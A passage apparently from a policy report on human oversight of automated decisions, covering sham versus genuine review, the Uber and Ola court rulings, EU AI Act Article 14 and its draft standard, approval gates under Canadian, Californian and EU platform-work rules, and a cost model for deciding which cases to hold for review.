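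Colorado's definition does not forbid an underwriter who reads every file from always agreeing with the system, since a person who weighs the evidence and reaches the same answer has not defaulted to the system's. The ICO's 2019 position was that routine agreement could make decisions count as solely automated only if reviewers also could not demonstrate that they had genuinely assessed the outputs. Police in Durham, England, had a tool called HART that rated suspects' risk of reoffending, and the EDPS presents it as a case of excessive reliance because officers frequently followed its ratings. That is a reason to suspect deference, but officers would also have followed the ratings often if most of them were sound.

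How suspicious to be of a reviewer who always agrees with the system depends on the number of cases and the system's error rate. Suppose an audit finds that one decline in 100 is wrong, and that errors fall at random. The chance that 50 consecutive declines contain no error is 0.99^50, or about 61%, so it isn't odd for an underwriter to agree with 50 in a row. For 500 declines the chance is about 0.7%, so an underwriter who agrees with all of them has almost certainly let a mistake through, however carefully they read. The legal standards are much better at identifying a sham review than a sincere one that catches nothing.

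Joint decisions raise a different problem, because authority may not belong to any one person. If two underwriters and the system each have one vote on a credit committee, the underwriters can overrule the system together, but neither can do so alone. Colorado's definition requires an individual with authority to override, so this committee probably falls short unless one underwriter has the final say. Sterz and colleagues allow several people to share responsibility if each meets the conditions. Their definition does not cover a group as such, although they think it could be extended to do so.

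Researchers have also described a division of labour that can make decisions more accurate while reducing the reviewer's authority. The system proposes a set of answers that contains the right one with a guaranteed minimum probability. If the set has one answer, the decision goes through automatically; if it has several, a person chooses among them. For certain tasks, researchers found that people were more accurate when they could choose only from the set. But if a benefits office assigned claimants to levels of support this way, nobody would review the single-answer cases, and reviewers of the other cases could not choose an answer the system had left out. The office might make fewer mistakes and still fail most of the legal tests. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026), a critique of vague claims to have a "human in the loop", recommends asking what people can see, when they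 can intervene and whether intervening has any meaningful effect. Those questions would at least reveal the limits on the office's reviewers.

### The Uber and Ola rulings

In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal had to judge a disputed human review at Uber, which had deactivated the accounts of several drivers in the UK and Portugal over suspected fraud. The drivers invoked the GDPR to find out how Uber had reached those decisions. Uber answered that the decisions were not solely automated, because employees on a specialist risk team in Kraków had reviewed them.

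The court considered the Uber employees' involvement little more than symbolic. Uber had not shown what qualifications or knowledge they had, and none of them had spoken to the drivers before the deactivations. In a parallel case, the court ordered Ola, another ride-hailing company, to explain how it used earnings profiles and "fraud probability scores" in automated decisions about drivers.

Uber's review team had a formal role, and the company could say where it was based, but that did not establish that the reviewers had understood or weighed anything. Uber had to provide the evidence about its reviewers, and its failure to do so counted against it. The court's attention to the lack of a conversation with the driver also goes beyond the newer standards. Neither Colorado's definition nor California's three conditions require a reviewer to hear from the person affected, and the ICO's draft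 expects this only when someone challenges a decision a machine has already made. When a driver is accused of fraud, the driver's account may be the only evidence the system did not have.

### What the UK regulator found among employers

Between March 2025 and January 2026, the ICO looked at how more than 30 employers used automated recruitment tools. The employers took part voluntarily, according to Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog. *Meaningful human involvement*, a chapter of the ICO's recruitment report, says that most of the employers believed their tools only supported decisions, but the evidence indicated that employers were using them in practice to make solely automated decisions.

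A typical tool gave each candidate a "fit" score based on written answers or skills tests. A hiring manager viewed the scores on a dashboard and manually selected people for the next stage. Employers offered this as proof of human involvement, but the ICO often saw signs that managers were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of low-scoring candidates. In its case study, a tool marks candidates red, amber or green. The manager is trained to review everyone, but concentrates on the greens, reads some of the ambers and glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO classes these rejections as solely automated.

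If a recruiter reads only the top 20 of 300 ranked CVs, the recruitment round includes both automated and human decisions. The ICO contrasts this with a recruiter who goes through all the scores and responses, also consults CVs, and then decides on each candidate. It expects employers either to work like the second recruiter or to accept that they are making automated decisions and provide the legal safeguards.

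The chapter does not give the number of employers that fell short, and the 30 or so volunteers are not a representative sample. Employers confident enough to invite the regulator in may well have been more careful than average. A survey of 1,000 UK personnel and recruitment professionals by Zinc, a background-checking company, is consistent with this, as 37% reported automating rejections entirely.

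Broader surveys look more reassuring. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft assessment of the guidance's likely impact, cites government research in which 84% of organisations using AI reported checking its outputs, 67% reported significant checking, and only 2% had no oversight. The ICO nonetheless concludes that practice varies widely and that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently. The survey figures are self-reported and cover all kinds of AI, including uses that involve no decisions about people.

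The assessment also reports that only 1% of UK businesses that handle digital personal data said they used automated decision-making in 2024. The ICO attributes the low figure partly to organisations calling their systems "decision support" because they keep some human involvement. Most of the employers in its recruitment findings had done the same, so the true share could be a good deal higher.

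### Records that could show a review was real

Uber lost its argument because it lacked evidence, and the employers could not consistently show how they kept managers from relying on the scores. The laws offer limited guidance on what to record. Colorado requires deployers to keep records that demonstrate compliance for at least three years, but the act's examples, such as version numbers and logs of software changes, are about the system rather than the reviewer. The ICO advises organisations to record how a person reviewed each decision, and to use systems that keep an audit trail of the main decision points and the factors considered.

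For the electrician's application, a useful record would identify the underwriter and their training, list the documents they opened, and give a reason that refers to something in her file. Someone who had read nothing could write "Score below 580", but not "Debt listed at an address where the applicant has never lived". Logs of opened documents and time spent are weaker evidence, since an underwriter can leave a file open without reading it.

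The order in which reviewers see information can provide better proof of independent review. Sterz and colleagues discuss showing reviewers the system's output only after they have made up their own minds, so that the score does not influence how they read the case. If the lender also saved the underwriter's provisional answer, it would have two independent judgments of each application and a record of what happened when they differed.

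The override rate, the share of reviewed outputs that reviewers change, is easy to calculate but also easy to misread. A low rate may mean that the system is good or that the reviewer is inattentive, and a high rate doesn't prove that the reviewer is careful, because some people override outputs to feel needed. The rate is more informative alongside the results of appeals, which the ICO advises organisations to monitor for signs that the system is performing badly. Suppose the lender's underwriter signs off all 360 declines a day without changing any, 18 applicants appeal, and the appeals desk reverses six. The underwriter missed the evidence for those six reversals if it was already in the files, but may have done everything the files allowed if the applicants supplied it only on appeal.

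## Building a system that people can oversee

An underwriter can read only the files that the lender's software displays and change only what it allows. If the lender bought its scoring system, another company set those limits. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act therefore addresses the provider, the organisation that develops a system and places it on the market. The 2026 amendments delayed the article but did not change its wording, as the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows.

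### The design duty

Under Article 14(1), providers must design high-risk systems, including their interfaces, so that people can oversee them effectively during use. A provider that sells a scoring system with no way to change a decline breaches this duty, even if its customers employ excellent underwriters. Article 26(2) makes the deployer responsible for staffing.

Under Article 14(2), human oversight aims to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, especially those that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, such as those on data and accuracy. The underwriter is therefore an extra safeguard. A provider that knows its name-matching is poor should fix it rather than rely on underwriters to notice the errors.

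Risks from reasonably foreseeable misuse also count. Such misuse is use outside the intended purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour. Suppose the provider's instructions tell underwriters to read the credit file before confirming a decline. With 360 declines a day, some underwriters will look only at the score, and the provider could reasonably foresee this. It could respond by making the screen open on the file.

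Article 14(3) requires oversight measures that match the system's risks, its level of autonomy and the context of use, but the Act gives no scale for judging what matches. A score that declines applicants by itself calls for stronger measures than the same score placed in a file that an underwriter reads anyway. Staff can realistically read every file at a credit union with ten applications a week, but probably not at a lender with 1,200 a day. As a rule of thumb, Spain's AI supervisory agency advises in its guide to Article 14 that the less oversight people can exercise, the more demanding the checks and governance around the system must be (AESIA, 2025).

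### What the provider builds and what the lender does

Under the Act, the provider can build oversight measures into the system, where technically feasible, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. An override button is a built-in measure, while a rule that two underwriters must be on duty until six o'clock is a measure for the deployer. Article 13 requires the provider to describe all these measures in the instructions for use.

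Article 14(1) requires the system itself to make oversight possible, so a provider cannot rely on the word "either" to leave everything to its customers. For example, an instruction to check the credit file is useless if the software receives only a score from the bureau and cannot display the file.

Under AESIA's more detailed division of the work, the provider supplies the monitoring interface and the technical means for each level of human involvement. The deployer chooses the level, writes procedures for its staff, and runs acceptance tests to confirm that the system supports what the law requires. This leaves a gap that documentation cannot close, because a provider can specify a review by trained underwriters but cannot make the lender hire any.

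A lender that develops a scoring system for its own use is both provider and deployer, because the Act counts supplying a system for one's own use as putting it into service. The lender therefore has both the design duty and the staffing duty, and cannot blame a gap in someone else's instructions.

### Five abilities on the lender's screen

Article 14(4) lists five things that the provider must enable overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate".

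An overseer must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, and to monitor it for anomalies and malfunctions. If the provider tested its score mainly on salaried employees, the screen should display a warning beside the electrician's score of 540 that scores are less reliable for self-employed people. Article 13 also requires the instructions to include specifications for the input data "when appropriate". A provider might specify that a bureau file should match the applicant's name, date of birth and address, and the screen could then show that the electrician's file matched on name alone. This partly answers the criticism by Sterz and colleagues that Article 14 never mentions the input. To monitor the system, the underwriter needs figures on the whole day's decisions, such as the share of declines by type of employment, and a way to hold the affected cases when something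 looks wrong.

The overseer must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. This is the weakest requirement on the list, because people can know about a tendency and still give in to it. A banner reading "Scores can be wrong" would arguably satisfy the wording. AESIA goes further and recommends training and a test mode in which errors are inserted on purpose. The provider could also hide the score until the underwriter has opened the credit file.

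The third ability is interpreting the output correctly, which is hard to do from a score of 540 alone. AESIA recommends moving from general information to particulars, adapting the language to the reader, and using counterfactuals, which show what change in the facts would have changed the result. An explanation such as "Main factor: payment history" fits thousands of applicants. An underwriter who reads "Without the unpaid debt, the score would be 615" can see that the decline depends entirely on one entry, which is therefore worth checking. The calculation still assumes that the debt is correct, so the underwriter needs a link from the explanation to the record behind it.

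Overseers must be able, in any particular situation, to decide not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. This depends on more than the reviewer's interface. If the lender's loan software cannot save an application with an empty score field, an underwriter cannot do without the score, even if the manual says otherwise. The lender also needs a way to assess applications without the system, with access to bank statements and someone who knows how to read them.

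Finally, overseers must be able to intervene in the system's operation or interrupt it with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts in a safe state. A safe state is harder to define for loans than for a machine with moving parts. Holding unsent declines seems safe enough, but holding approvals could cause an applicant to lose a house purchase. The provider has to decide in advance what happens to half-processed applications. AESIA wants an immediate way to switch the system off at every level of human involvement, and a continuity plan for the work the system was doing.

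Article 12 requires high-risk systems to log events automatically. It requires those logs to include the names of the people who verified a result only for remote biometric identification, where Article 14(5) generally requires two people to confirm a match. It sets no such minimum for credit scoring, so a lender that wants proof of who used these controls may have to ask for it. AESIA recommends that any system record both what it proposed or did and what the responsible person finally decided.

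It is easy to check that a system has controls for oversight, but much harder to check that the oversight is effective, because that depends on the people as well as the product. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) argues that traditional methods cannot easily test for effective oversight, whereas an assessor can test requirements such as documentation, cybersecurity and accuracy against checklists and thresholds.

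### What a harmonised standard does

The Act leaves much of this detail to harmonised standards, technical specifications that the European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. If a system conforms to such a standard, and the Commission has published a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities must presume that the system meets the legal requirements the standard covers. The European Commission explains that this presumption of conformity shifts the burden of proof to the authorities.

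Standards are voluntary. A provider can meet Article 14 in its own way, but it must then document how it did so. The presumption matters especially for credit scoring because, under Article 43, providers assess these systems themselves and no outside body examines them before sale. (Providers of biometric systems may do so only if they have fully applied a harmonised standard or a substitute issued by the Commission; otherwise an independent body must be involved.) The lender's provider would declare its own product compliant and cite the standard, and an authority that disagreed would have to show what was wrong.

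The presumption covers the requirements for the system but not the deployer's duties, so it does not help a lender that gives a well-designed screen to an untrained underwriter.

At a committee meeting in November 2025, the Commission pressed for "long-overdue standards", according to *The state of play on European standards supporting the AI Act*, a report from CEN-CENELEC, the two bodies drafting them. Leaseurope, a leasing industry association, reports that the Commission proposed that same month to start the high-risk duties only once standards or substitutes were available, and by 2 December 2027 at the latest for listed uses. The legislators instead made 2 December 2027 the fixed date for those uses. According to the preamble to the European Union's amending regulation, keeping the August 2026 date would have risked a significant rise in costs, partly because the standards were late.

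That is an argument about cost and uncertainty. Article 14 was complete without a standard, and a provider of credit scores could have assessed its product against the text of the Act. But it would have lacked the presumption of conformity, and might have had to rebuild the product once a standard appeared. Because the date is now fixed, the duties will begin in December 2027 even if the standard is late again. In that case the Commission may, under certain conditions, adopt its own common specifications, which carry the same presumption.

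### The draft standard on human oversight

The relevant draft is prEN 18229-3. The entry for it from DIN, the German standards body, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), gives 7 August 2026 as the publication date and 7 October as the end of the public enquiry, in which national members and others comment. No result was apparent by early December. Two older guides, AESIA's and *Human oversight for high‑risk AI systems* (2026) from the German engineering association VDE, refer readers to Part 1 of the series, but that part now covers only logging, as iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1* shows.

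To speed up their AI standards, CEN and CENELEC decided in 2025 that a draft can skip the formal vote after a positive enquiry, with the committee dealing with the comments in the next version (*Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, 2025). If that happens here, the first edition could be published with weaknesses that commenters have already pointed out. The standard would still give no presumption of conformity until the Commission had verified that it meets the Act's requirements, a step the European Ombudsman insists on.

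The draft is mainly for providers and applies to every sector, according to *AI trustworthiness framework*, an entry from the EU-funded standards project StandICT.eu. DIN sells the text, and the public table of contents gives only the clause headings. In order, these cover identifying risk scenarios, a "reaction timeframe", and selecting and documenting measures. The measures fall into three categories: retrospective review, alert-triggered intervention and continuous monitoring.

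The headings do not reveal what each clause requires, but on their ordinary meaning a provider could apply them to the lender like this.

| What could go wrong | Time to react | A measure that fits |
|---|---|---|
| The bureau attaches a stranger's debt to one applicant | Until the decline goes out at six o'clock | An alert on weak matches, which sends the case to an underwriter |
| A new version of the score behaves oddly on its first day | Hours | Continuous monitoring by an analyst who watches results as they arrive |
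| The score slowly becomes less accurate for self-employed people | Months | Retrospective review of a sample |

Starting from scenarios matters because a measure that detects one fault can miss another. Suppose the lender normally declines 30% of applicants, or about 60 of the first 200 on a given day, and sets an alert at 80. If applications are independent, chance alone would push the count that high less than once in 500 days, so the alert would catch a broken data feed by midday with few false alarms. But it would never catch the electrician's problem. If one decline in 100 results from a wrong match, that adds about four declines a day, while the daily total typically varies by about 16 in either direction, so catching a case like hers requires an alert on the match itself.

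Another heading concerns the "technical infeasibility of real-time human intervention". A system that blocks a suspicious card payment in half a second leaves no time for a person to act. *Recital 73* of the AI Act mentions one possible substitute, built-in operational constraints that the system cannot override. For instance, the lender's provider could bar automatic declines wherever the bureau file matches on name alone. Much will depend on how strictly the clause defines infeasibility. It is technically feasible for a lender to hold a loan decline for a few hours, even if it has advertised an answer in 60 seconds.

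The draft has separate clauses for four functions that the Act mentions together or in passing: disregarding an output, overriding it, reversing it, and moving the system to a safe state. An underwriter who disregards the score assesses the application afresh and may still decline it. An underwriter who overrides a decline replaces it with an approval. Reversal is the hardest to design for if the decline has already taken effect, because the correction has to reach the letter, the lender's records and any other firm that received the result. A provider that offered a single "change decision" button might well have built only an override.

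Further headings cover overload, testing for automation bias, and limits on the residual risk connected with measures that deployers carry out. Those limits could restrict how much a provider may leave to its customers. The Act restricts this only loosely.

Critics have objected that such questions depend on a text that costs upwards of €105 and comes from private standards bodies. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that Teresa Anjinho, the EU's ombudswoman, asked the Commission on 27 November 2026 to make the development of AI standards more open. An international guidance document on the same subject, listed in DIN's *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025), is also in preparation, but following it would not in itself give a provider the presumption.

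### Approving first or checking afterwards

AESIA's non-binding guide from December 2025 describes three levels of human involvement. The first, "human in command", applies to every system and requires a person to bear ultimate responsibility and make the critical decisions. AESIA usually recommends the second, "human in the loop", for high-risk uses, even when the volume is high. At the third level, "human on the loop", a person reviews actions afterwards and can reverse them. AESIA advises against relying on this in high-risk cases because the harm to people's rights may be hard to undo.

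One of AESIA's examples is a system that proposes amounts of financial aid for families. An official validates each amount against the family's economic and social circumstances. AESIA chooses this level of oversight because the decision can wait and matters a great deal to the family. Both reasons also apply to a loan.

AESIA's guide, though, uses "on the loop" only for checking afterwards, so its advice does not address an underwriter who can still pull declines before six o'clock.

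The draft standard seems to allow later checks more readily, since it lists retrospective review as a separate category of measure. The headings don't show whether such review can ever be enough on its own for a decision like a loan. The Act's wording leaves some room for it. Article 14(1) requires effective oversight while the *system* is in use, which lasts longer than any one decision, and the word "reverse" suggests that some corrections will come late. But an overseer who sees only finished cases can hardly decide "in any particular situation" not to use the system.

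AESIA asks deployers to choose one level for each use, while the draft's structure lets a provider match different measures to different faults in the same system.

In preferring prior approval, AESIA also assumes that the approver will catch the mistakes. The EDPS warns that deployers and affected people may wrongly expect human operators to detect every anomaly, and that rules built on simplistic assumptions about oversight can weaken the safeguards. Baum and Laux's argument for a well-run monitoring role over a nominal approver is strongest here. Suppose a lender has one underwriter and 360 declines a day. If the underwriter must approve every decline, each gets 80 seconds in an eight-hour day. If the system instead flags the most doubtful 5%, the underwriter can spend almost 27 minutes on each of those 18 cases.

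With 27 minutes per file, an underwriter could telephone the electrician and ask about the debt. But nobody would read the other 342 declines, so they would remain solely automated decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR. The system also has to flag the right 18 files. If the provider never listed a mistaken match among its risk scenarios, the system would not flag the electrician's file, and an underwriter who spent 80 seconds on every decline would have had a better chance of noticing the stranger's debt.

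## Approval gates before a decision takes effect

An approval gate is a point at which a decision or action waits until a person approves it. An organisation can hold every case and review each one quickly, or hold only the doubtful cases and review them at length. Some laws settle part of that choice by specifying decisions that must wait for a person's approval. Where the law leaves the choice open, the organisation has to weigh the cost of each review against the mistakes a reviewer is likely to catch.

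### What a gate holds, shows and records

Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, distinguish prediction, recommendation, decision and execution. A gate can come after any of these stages. In the electrician's case, the prediction is her score of 540, the recommendation is to decline, and the decision is the lender's refusal. Execution means sending the letter and updating her customer record. A gate protects her only if it comes before all of the execution. If the software first writes "declined" to a database that the lender's mortgage team also uses, and then asks the underwriter for approval, the underwriter can stop only the letter.

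The approver needs to see the proposed outcome, the evidence for it and what approval will trigger. Many gates present one recommendation to accept or reject. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) suggest in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that a gate could instead offer alternatives to choose between. For the electrician, these might be declining the loan, offering a smaller one, or checking the unpaid debt with the creditor. Seeing the last option would at least alert an underwriter to the possibility that the debt isn't the electrician's.

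The range of answers matters just as much. If an underwriter can only approve the decline or return the file, a returned file will score 540 again because the data hasn't changed. The underwriter has to be able to replace the decline with another decision, correct the data and rerun the score, ask for more evidence, or pass the case to someone senior. The lender's escalation rules must also cover files that nobody answers.

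An approval should cover only the information the approver reviewed. Suppose an underwriter confirms a loan denial at two o'clock, the credit bureau corrects the applicant's file at four, and the lender sends the denial letter at six. Unless the software cancels the approval and requests another review after the correction, the lender's log will show that a human approved the decision, even though no one reviewed the corrected file.

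That log should therefore keep the version of the file shown on the screen along with the answer. The ICO's *Human review* advises organisations to record reviewers' decisions and the reasons for them, including any steps reviewers took to challenge or override the system. Article 19 of the AI Act, in the text published by Osborne Clarke, requires providers to keep the automatic logs they control for at least six months. An applicant may well complain later than that, so a lender has reason to keep its own records for longer.

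### Four ways of choosing what to hold

Laws and policies differ on which automated decisions need human approval before they take effect. Canada's federal government bases the requirement on the system's likely impact, and California bases it on whether the patient gets the care requested. The EU's Platform Work Directive requires approval for particular acts against a worker. Article 14(5) of the AI Act covers one technology and requires confirmation by two people.

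| Rule | What waits for a person | What can go ahead without one |
|---|---|---|
| Canada's directive | Every final decision where the system is at Level III or IV | Decisions by systems at Level I or II |
| California's SB 1120 | Denying, delaying or changing care on grounds of medical necessity | Approving the care as requested |
| EU Platform Work Directive | Restricting, suspending or ending a worker's account or contract | Decisions without comparable harm, such as routine job offers |
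| AI Act, Article 14(5) | Any action based on a remote biometric match, until two people confirm it | Searches on which nobody acts |

### Canada's impact levels

The April 2023 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* allows systems at Levels I and II to decide without direct human involvement. At Levels III and IV, where the effects are often hard or impossible to reverse, a person must make the final decision and the process must include specific points for human intervention. The system itself also needs approval before it operates, from the department's deputy head at Level III and from the Treasury Board, a cabinet committee, at Level IV.

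The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* explains that the directive covers partial automation, including cases in which an officer makes the final decision. A department cannot take a system out of the directive by adding an official, so it has much less to gain from a nominal reviewer than a company trying to avoid Article 22 of the GDPR.

In November 2024 the Canadian government proposed that humans continue to make the final decision at the two upper levels. Under its *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), people would also review the system's recommendations for accuracy and appropriateness and be able to override them. Departments would document overrides and use them to find faults, and a refused client would learn how officers had used the system's output. The government amended the directive on 24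 June 2025, according to its *Progress on AI in government*. Departments had until 24 June 2026 to bring older systems into line, according to *Responsible AI in the Canadian Public Sector* in The Button Newsletter, which a consultancy publishes.

A questionnaire determines a system's level. The May 2026 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 risk questions worth up to 169 points in total, and a system reaches Level III at 51% of the maximum, or about 86 points. Most simple tools score well below that. For example, one of the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* gives a score of 30, which is Level I, to a system for categorising and triaging material.

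The scoring makes the requirement for a human decision weaker than the directive's wording suggests. Questions about the type of decision and its impact together account for at most 60 points, about 36% of the total. A system could score the maximum on both and still be at Level II if it scored nothing for its data, algorithm and other features. That is unlikely, since a system that can badly harm people usually handles sensitive data too, but features unrelated to the harm can still determine whether a person must make the decision.

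Good risk management also lowers the score. A department that earns at least 80% of the 77 mitigation points may deduct 15% from its risk score. A system with 98 risk points (58%) and 61 mitigation points is at Level III, where a person must make each final decision. With 62 mitigation points, its risk score falls to 83.3 (49%) and it drops to Level II. Consultations and data checks reduce risk, but they are a poor substitute for a person looking at the individual case. Under the tool's instructions, departments also choose the lowest-scoring option when they do not know an answer, so an unknown risk is scored as if it were absent.

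### Refusals of medical care in California

SB 1120, in force since January 2025, applies to health plans and insurers that use software to judge whether a treatment is medically necessary. The software may not deny, delay or modify care on the basis of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or another qualified health professional may decide whether a treatment is necessary, after considering the treating clinician's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances.

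Software may still approve a request without a doctor. Human review is required only for refusals, where a mistake hurts the patient, since a wrong approval mainly costs the insurer money. The requirement also covers partial refusals. If a doctor requests twenty physiotherapy sessions and the software would allow ten, the insurer must treat that as a modification and give the case to a professional.

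The word "delay" is harder to apply, because a request that waits for a professional is delayed even if it is eventually approved. An insurer whose software approves easy requests in seconds and queues the rest could argue that staffing, not the software, causes the queue. The patient waits either way, so how useful the gate is depends on deadlines and staffing.

### Suspending a platform worker

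Directive (EU) 2024/2831 on platform work covers companies such as ride-hailing and delivery apps. Article 10(5) requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or end a worker's account or contract, or any decision that causes equivalent harm. It protects self-employed workers as well as employees. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and a platform's duties depend on that law.

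A list of acts is easier to apply than an impact score. Uber's deactivation of drivers' accounts, for example, would clearly qualify without a questionnaire. The phrase about equivalent harm matters because a platform could leave an account open but stop offering its owner work. Courts would have to decide how few offers amount to a suspension.

The directive also requires platforms to give the people who oversee automated systems the competence, training and authority to override decisions, and bars platforms from dismissing or disciplining them for doing that job. An employee who reinstates a driver against a fraud score therefore has some legal protection if the score later proves right. The standards for reviewers in Colorado, California and the UK mostly do not address the risk that reviewers will be punished for overriding a decision.

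Article 10(5) contains no exception for emergencies. If a passenger reports an assault at three in the morning, the platform needs someone on duty to suspend the driver. This requirement is probably right, because a false report can deprive the driver of a livelihood, but staffing the gate around the clock is expensive.

### Two people for a biometric match

Article 14(5) of the EU AI Act applies to remote biometric identification, which compares people's faces or other physical features with a database, typically at a distance and without their active involvement. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule does not cover credit scoring, hiring or benefits.

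The requirement does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law treats it as disproportionate. Police and border agencies are among the most likely users of such systems, so this exception could remove much of the rule's practical effect. But an agency cannot claim the exception merely because a second check is inconvenient, since the law, not the agency, determines whether the requirement is disproportionate.

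AESIA asks for a written procedure for the two verifications as part of the system's governance. The Act leaves open who the two people should be. Recital 73 in its preamble allows them to come from the same organisation, and one may be the person operating the system, who is not the most detached judge of a match they have just found.

All four rules specify when a person must act, but they specify much less about the conditions in which that person works. In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) object to this habit of "carelessly placing a human in the loop" and argue that policymakers should regulate the combined system of person and machine. SB 1120 goes partway toward this by specifying the evidence a clinician must consider, and the Platform Work Directive does so by protecting reviewers. Canada's 2023 text comes closest to requiring only that a person be involved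 at the point of decision, although its upper levels also require training and peer review of the system.

### When a review is worth its cost

Where these rules don't apply, an organisation has to decide for itself which cases to hold. It can compare the expected cost of releasing a case with the expected cost of reviewing it.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| *p* | Chance that the system's output is wrong | Varies by case |
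| *s* | Share of errors that reviewers catch | 0.6 |
| *L* | Loss from an error that nobody catches | €500 |
| *c* | Cost of one review | €10 |
| *f* | Share of correct outputs that reviewers mistakenly override | 0.04 |
| *M* | Cost of a mistaken override | €200 |

Releasing a case without review costs *p·L* on average. With a review, the organisation pays *c*, still suffers the errors that the reviewer misses, and adds some new errors by overriding correct outputs. The expected cost is then *c* + *p*·(1 − *s*)·*L* + (1 − *p*)·*f·M*. Holding the case is cheaper when the first amount exceeds the second, which simplifies to:

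*p·s·L* > *c* + (1 − *p*)·*f·M*

The left side is the loss a review is expected to prevent, and the right side is the cost of the review, including the harm it does. Solving for *p* gives a threshold of (*c* + *f·M*) / (*s·L* + *f·M*). With the example figures, the threshold is 18/308, or about 5.8%.

A decline with a 10% chance of being wrong is therefore worth holding for review, because the review prevents an expected loss of €30 and costs €17.20. At 1%, the review prevents an expected loss of €3 and costs €17.92. If one decline in 100 is wrong and the lender can't tell which ones are more likely to be wrong, it does best to hold none of them. Holding pays only if the lender can pick out declines with a much higher risk of error, such as those in which the bureau matched the file by name alone.

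Mistaken overrides account for nearly half of the cost in these examples. An organisation that counted only the price of a review would set the threshold at 3.3% and would hold many cases where the review, including mistaken overrides, cost more than it saved.

The threshold also depends on how good the reviewers are. If they catch only 20% of errors, the threshold rises to about 17%, so by this arithmetic an organisation with worse reviewers should hold fewer cases. A manager could misuse this result to justify removing a gate that better training or a clearer screen would have fixed.

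An organisation can measure *s* by planting known errors and counting how many the reviewers find. AESIA would allow such errors only in test environments, because a planted error in live work could become a real one. Mitchell and colleagues propose planting them in an agent's output to check whether its user is still paying attention. A gate makes this fairly safe in live work, because the lender can slip an invented applicant into the day's files and program the software never to release that decision, whatever the underwriter answers.

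### Where the calculation misleads

The formula needs a calibrated estimate of *p*, meaning that about 5% of the cases rated 5% likely to be wrong turn out wrong. A scoring system's own confidence can be a poor guide. The system might rate the electrician's decline as 2% likely to be wrong because it assumes the bureau's file is correct and bases its estimate only on how people with such files tend to repay. If declines that rest on a name-only match are in fact wrong 15% of the time, a review would prevent an expected loss of €45 at a cost of €16.80. The lender would then give up €28.20 on average each time it released one of these declines without review.

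The lender has to review a random sample of low-risk declines to find wrong refusals among them, because the cases it holds won't reveal these errors. Even then it learns slowly. If it samples 18 declines a day, one in 100 is wrong and reviewers catch 60% of the errors, they will find about one error every nine working days. Repayment records do little to reveal wrong refusals, because refused applicants never had a chance to repay.

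The formula also doesn't specify whose losses to count. When a lender turns away a good customer, it may lose only €50 in profit, but the customer may lose €2,000 by borrowing elsewhere at a higher rate or missing a job because they have no van. With the other figures unchanged, a lender that counts only its own €50 holds declines above a risk of 47%, while one that counts the customer's €2,000 instead holds them above 1.5%.

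A wrong approval differs because the lender bears most of the loss. If a bad loan costs it €5,000, the same formula gives a threshold of 0.6%. A purely self-interested lender would therefore have people check its approvals and issue declines without review. SB 1120 requires the opposite pattern in health care, and this difference is a good reason for the law, rather than the company, to determine which cases people review.

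Legal duties apply whatever *p* is. If an insurer's software estimates a 99.9% probability that a scan is unnecessary, the formula would release the refusal, but in California a clinician must still decide. A person must also decide on a worker's suspension under the Platform Work Directive and on a Canadian decision at Level III. These rules may serve a purpose besides reducing expected errors, since a person facing a serious loss can reasonably want someone to have considered the case and to answer for the result. An organisation can still use the formula to add review above the legal minimum, for instance by choosing which refusals get a longer review or a second reviewer.

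Finally, the formula treats each case independently, but in practice *s* is likely to fall as reviewers get busier. The Alan Turing Institute's *Human-in-the-Loop Safeguards* lists bottlenecks, delay and decision fatigue among the limits of this kind of approval. A threshold that is right for 20 held cases a day may be wrong for 200, so setting it also requires considering the size of the review queue.

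### What a second reviewer adds

Two reviewers who each miss 40% of errors will both miss 16% of them (0.4 × 0.4) only if their misses are independent, meaning that when one reviewer misses an error, the other is no more likely to miss it.

Because some cases are harder than others, two reviewers' misses are not independent, even if the reviewers never communicate. Suppose half of all errors are easy and each reviewer catches 90% of them, while the other half are hard and each reviewer catches 30%. Each reviewer then catches 60% of errors overall. Both miss an easy error 1% of the time and a hard one 49% of the time, so together they miss 25% of errors, compared with 16% if their misses were independent. In the extreme case, every reviewer catches the same 60% of errors, and a second reviewer adds nothing.

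The electrician's case is close to that extreme if both underwriters read the same bureau file, in which the stranger's debt looks like hers. Two officers who compare the same blurred camera image with the same database photograph have a similar problem. The requirement in Article 14(5) that they verify the match "separately" should keep the second from copying the first if the software hides the first officer's answer, but it does not give either of them better evidence. An organisation would gain more by having one officer compare the images and the other check whether the person could have been at that place at that time.

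Adding a second reviewer also increases mistaken overrides. If both must confirm a match and each independently rejects 4% of correct matches, together they reject 7.8%. That increase may be acceptable for a police stop, but in other settings a wrong rejection could cause someone to lose access to a service.

With the same figures, a second reviewer whose errors are independent of the first's catches a further 24% of mistakes, and the formula shows that adding one is worthwhile when *p* exceeds about 14%. This assumes that both people review every held case and either can override. If the same cases are hard for both reviewers, as described above, the gain falls to 15% and the threshold rises to about 21%. An organisation that assumes independent errors will therefore tend to order second reviews too often and expect too much from them.

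### Approving what an AI agent does

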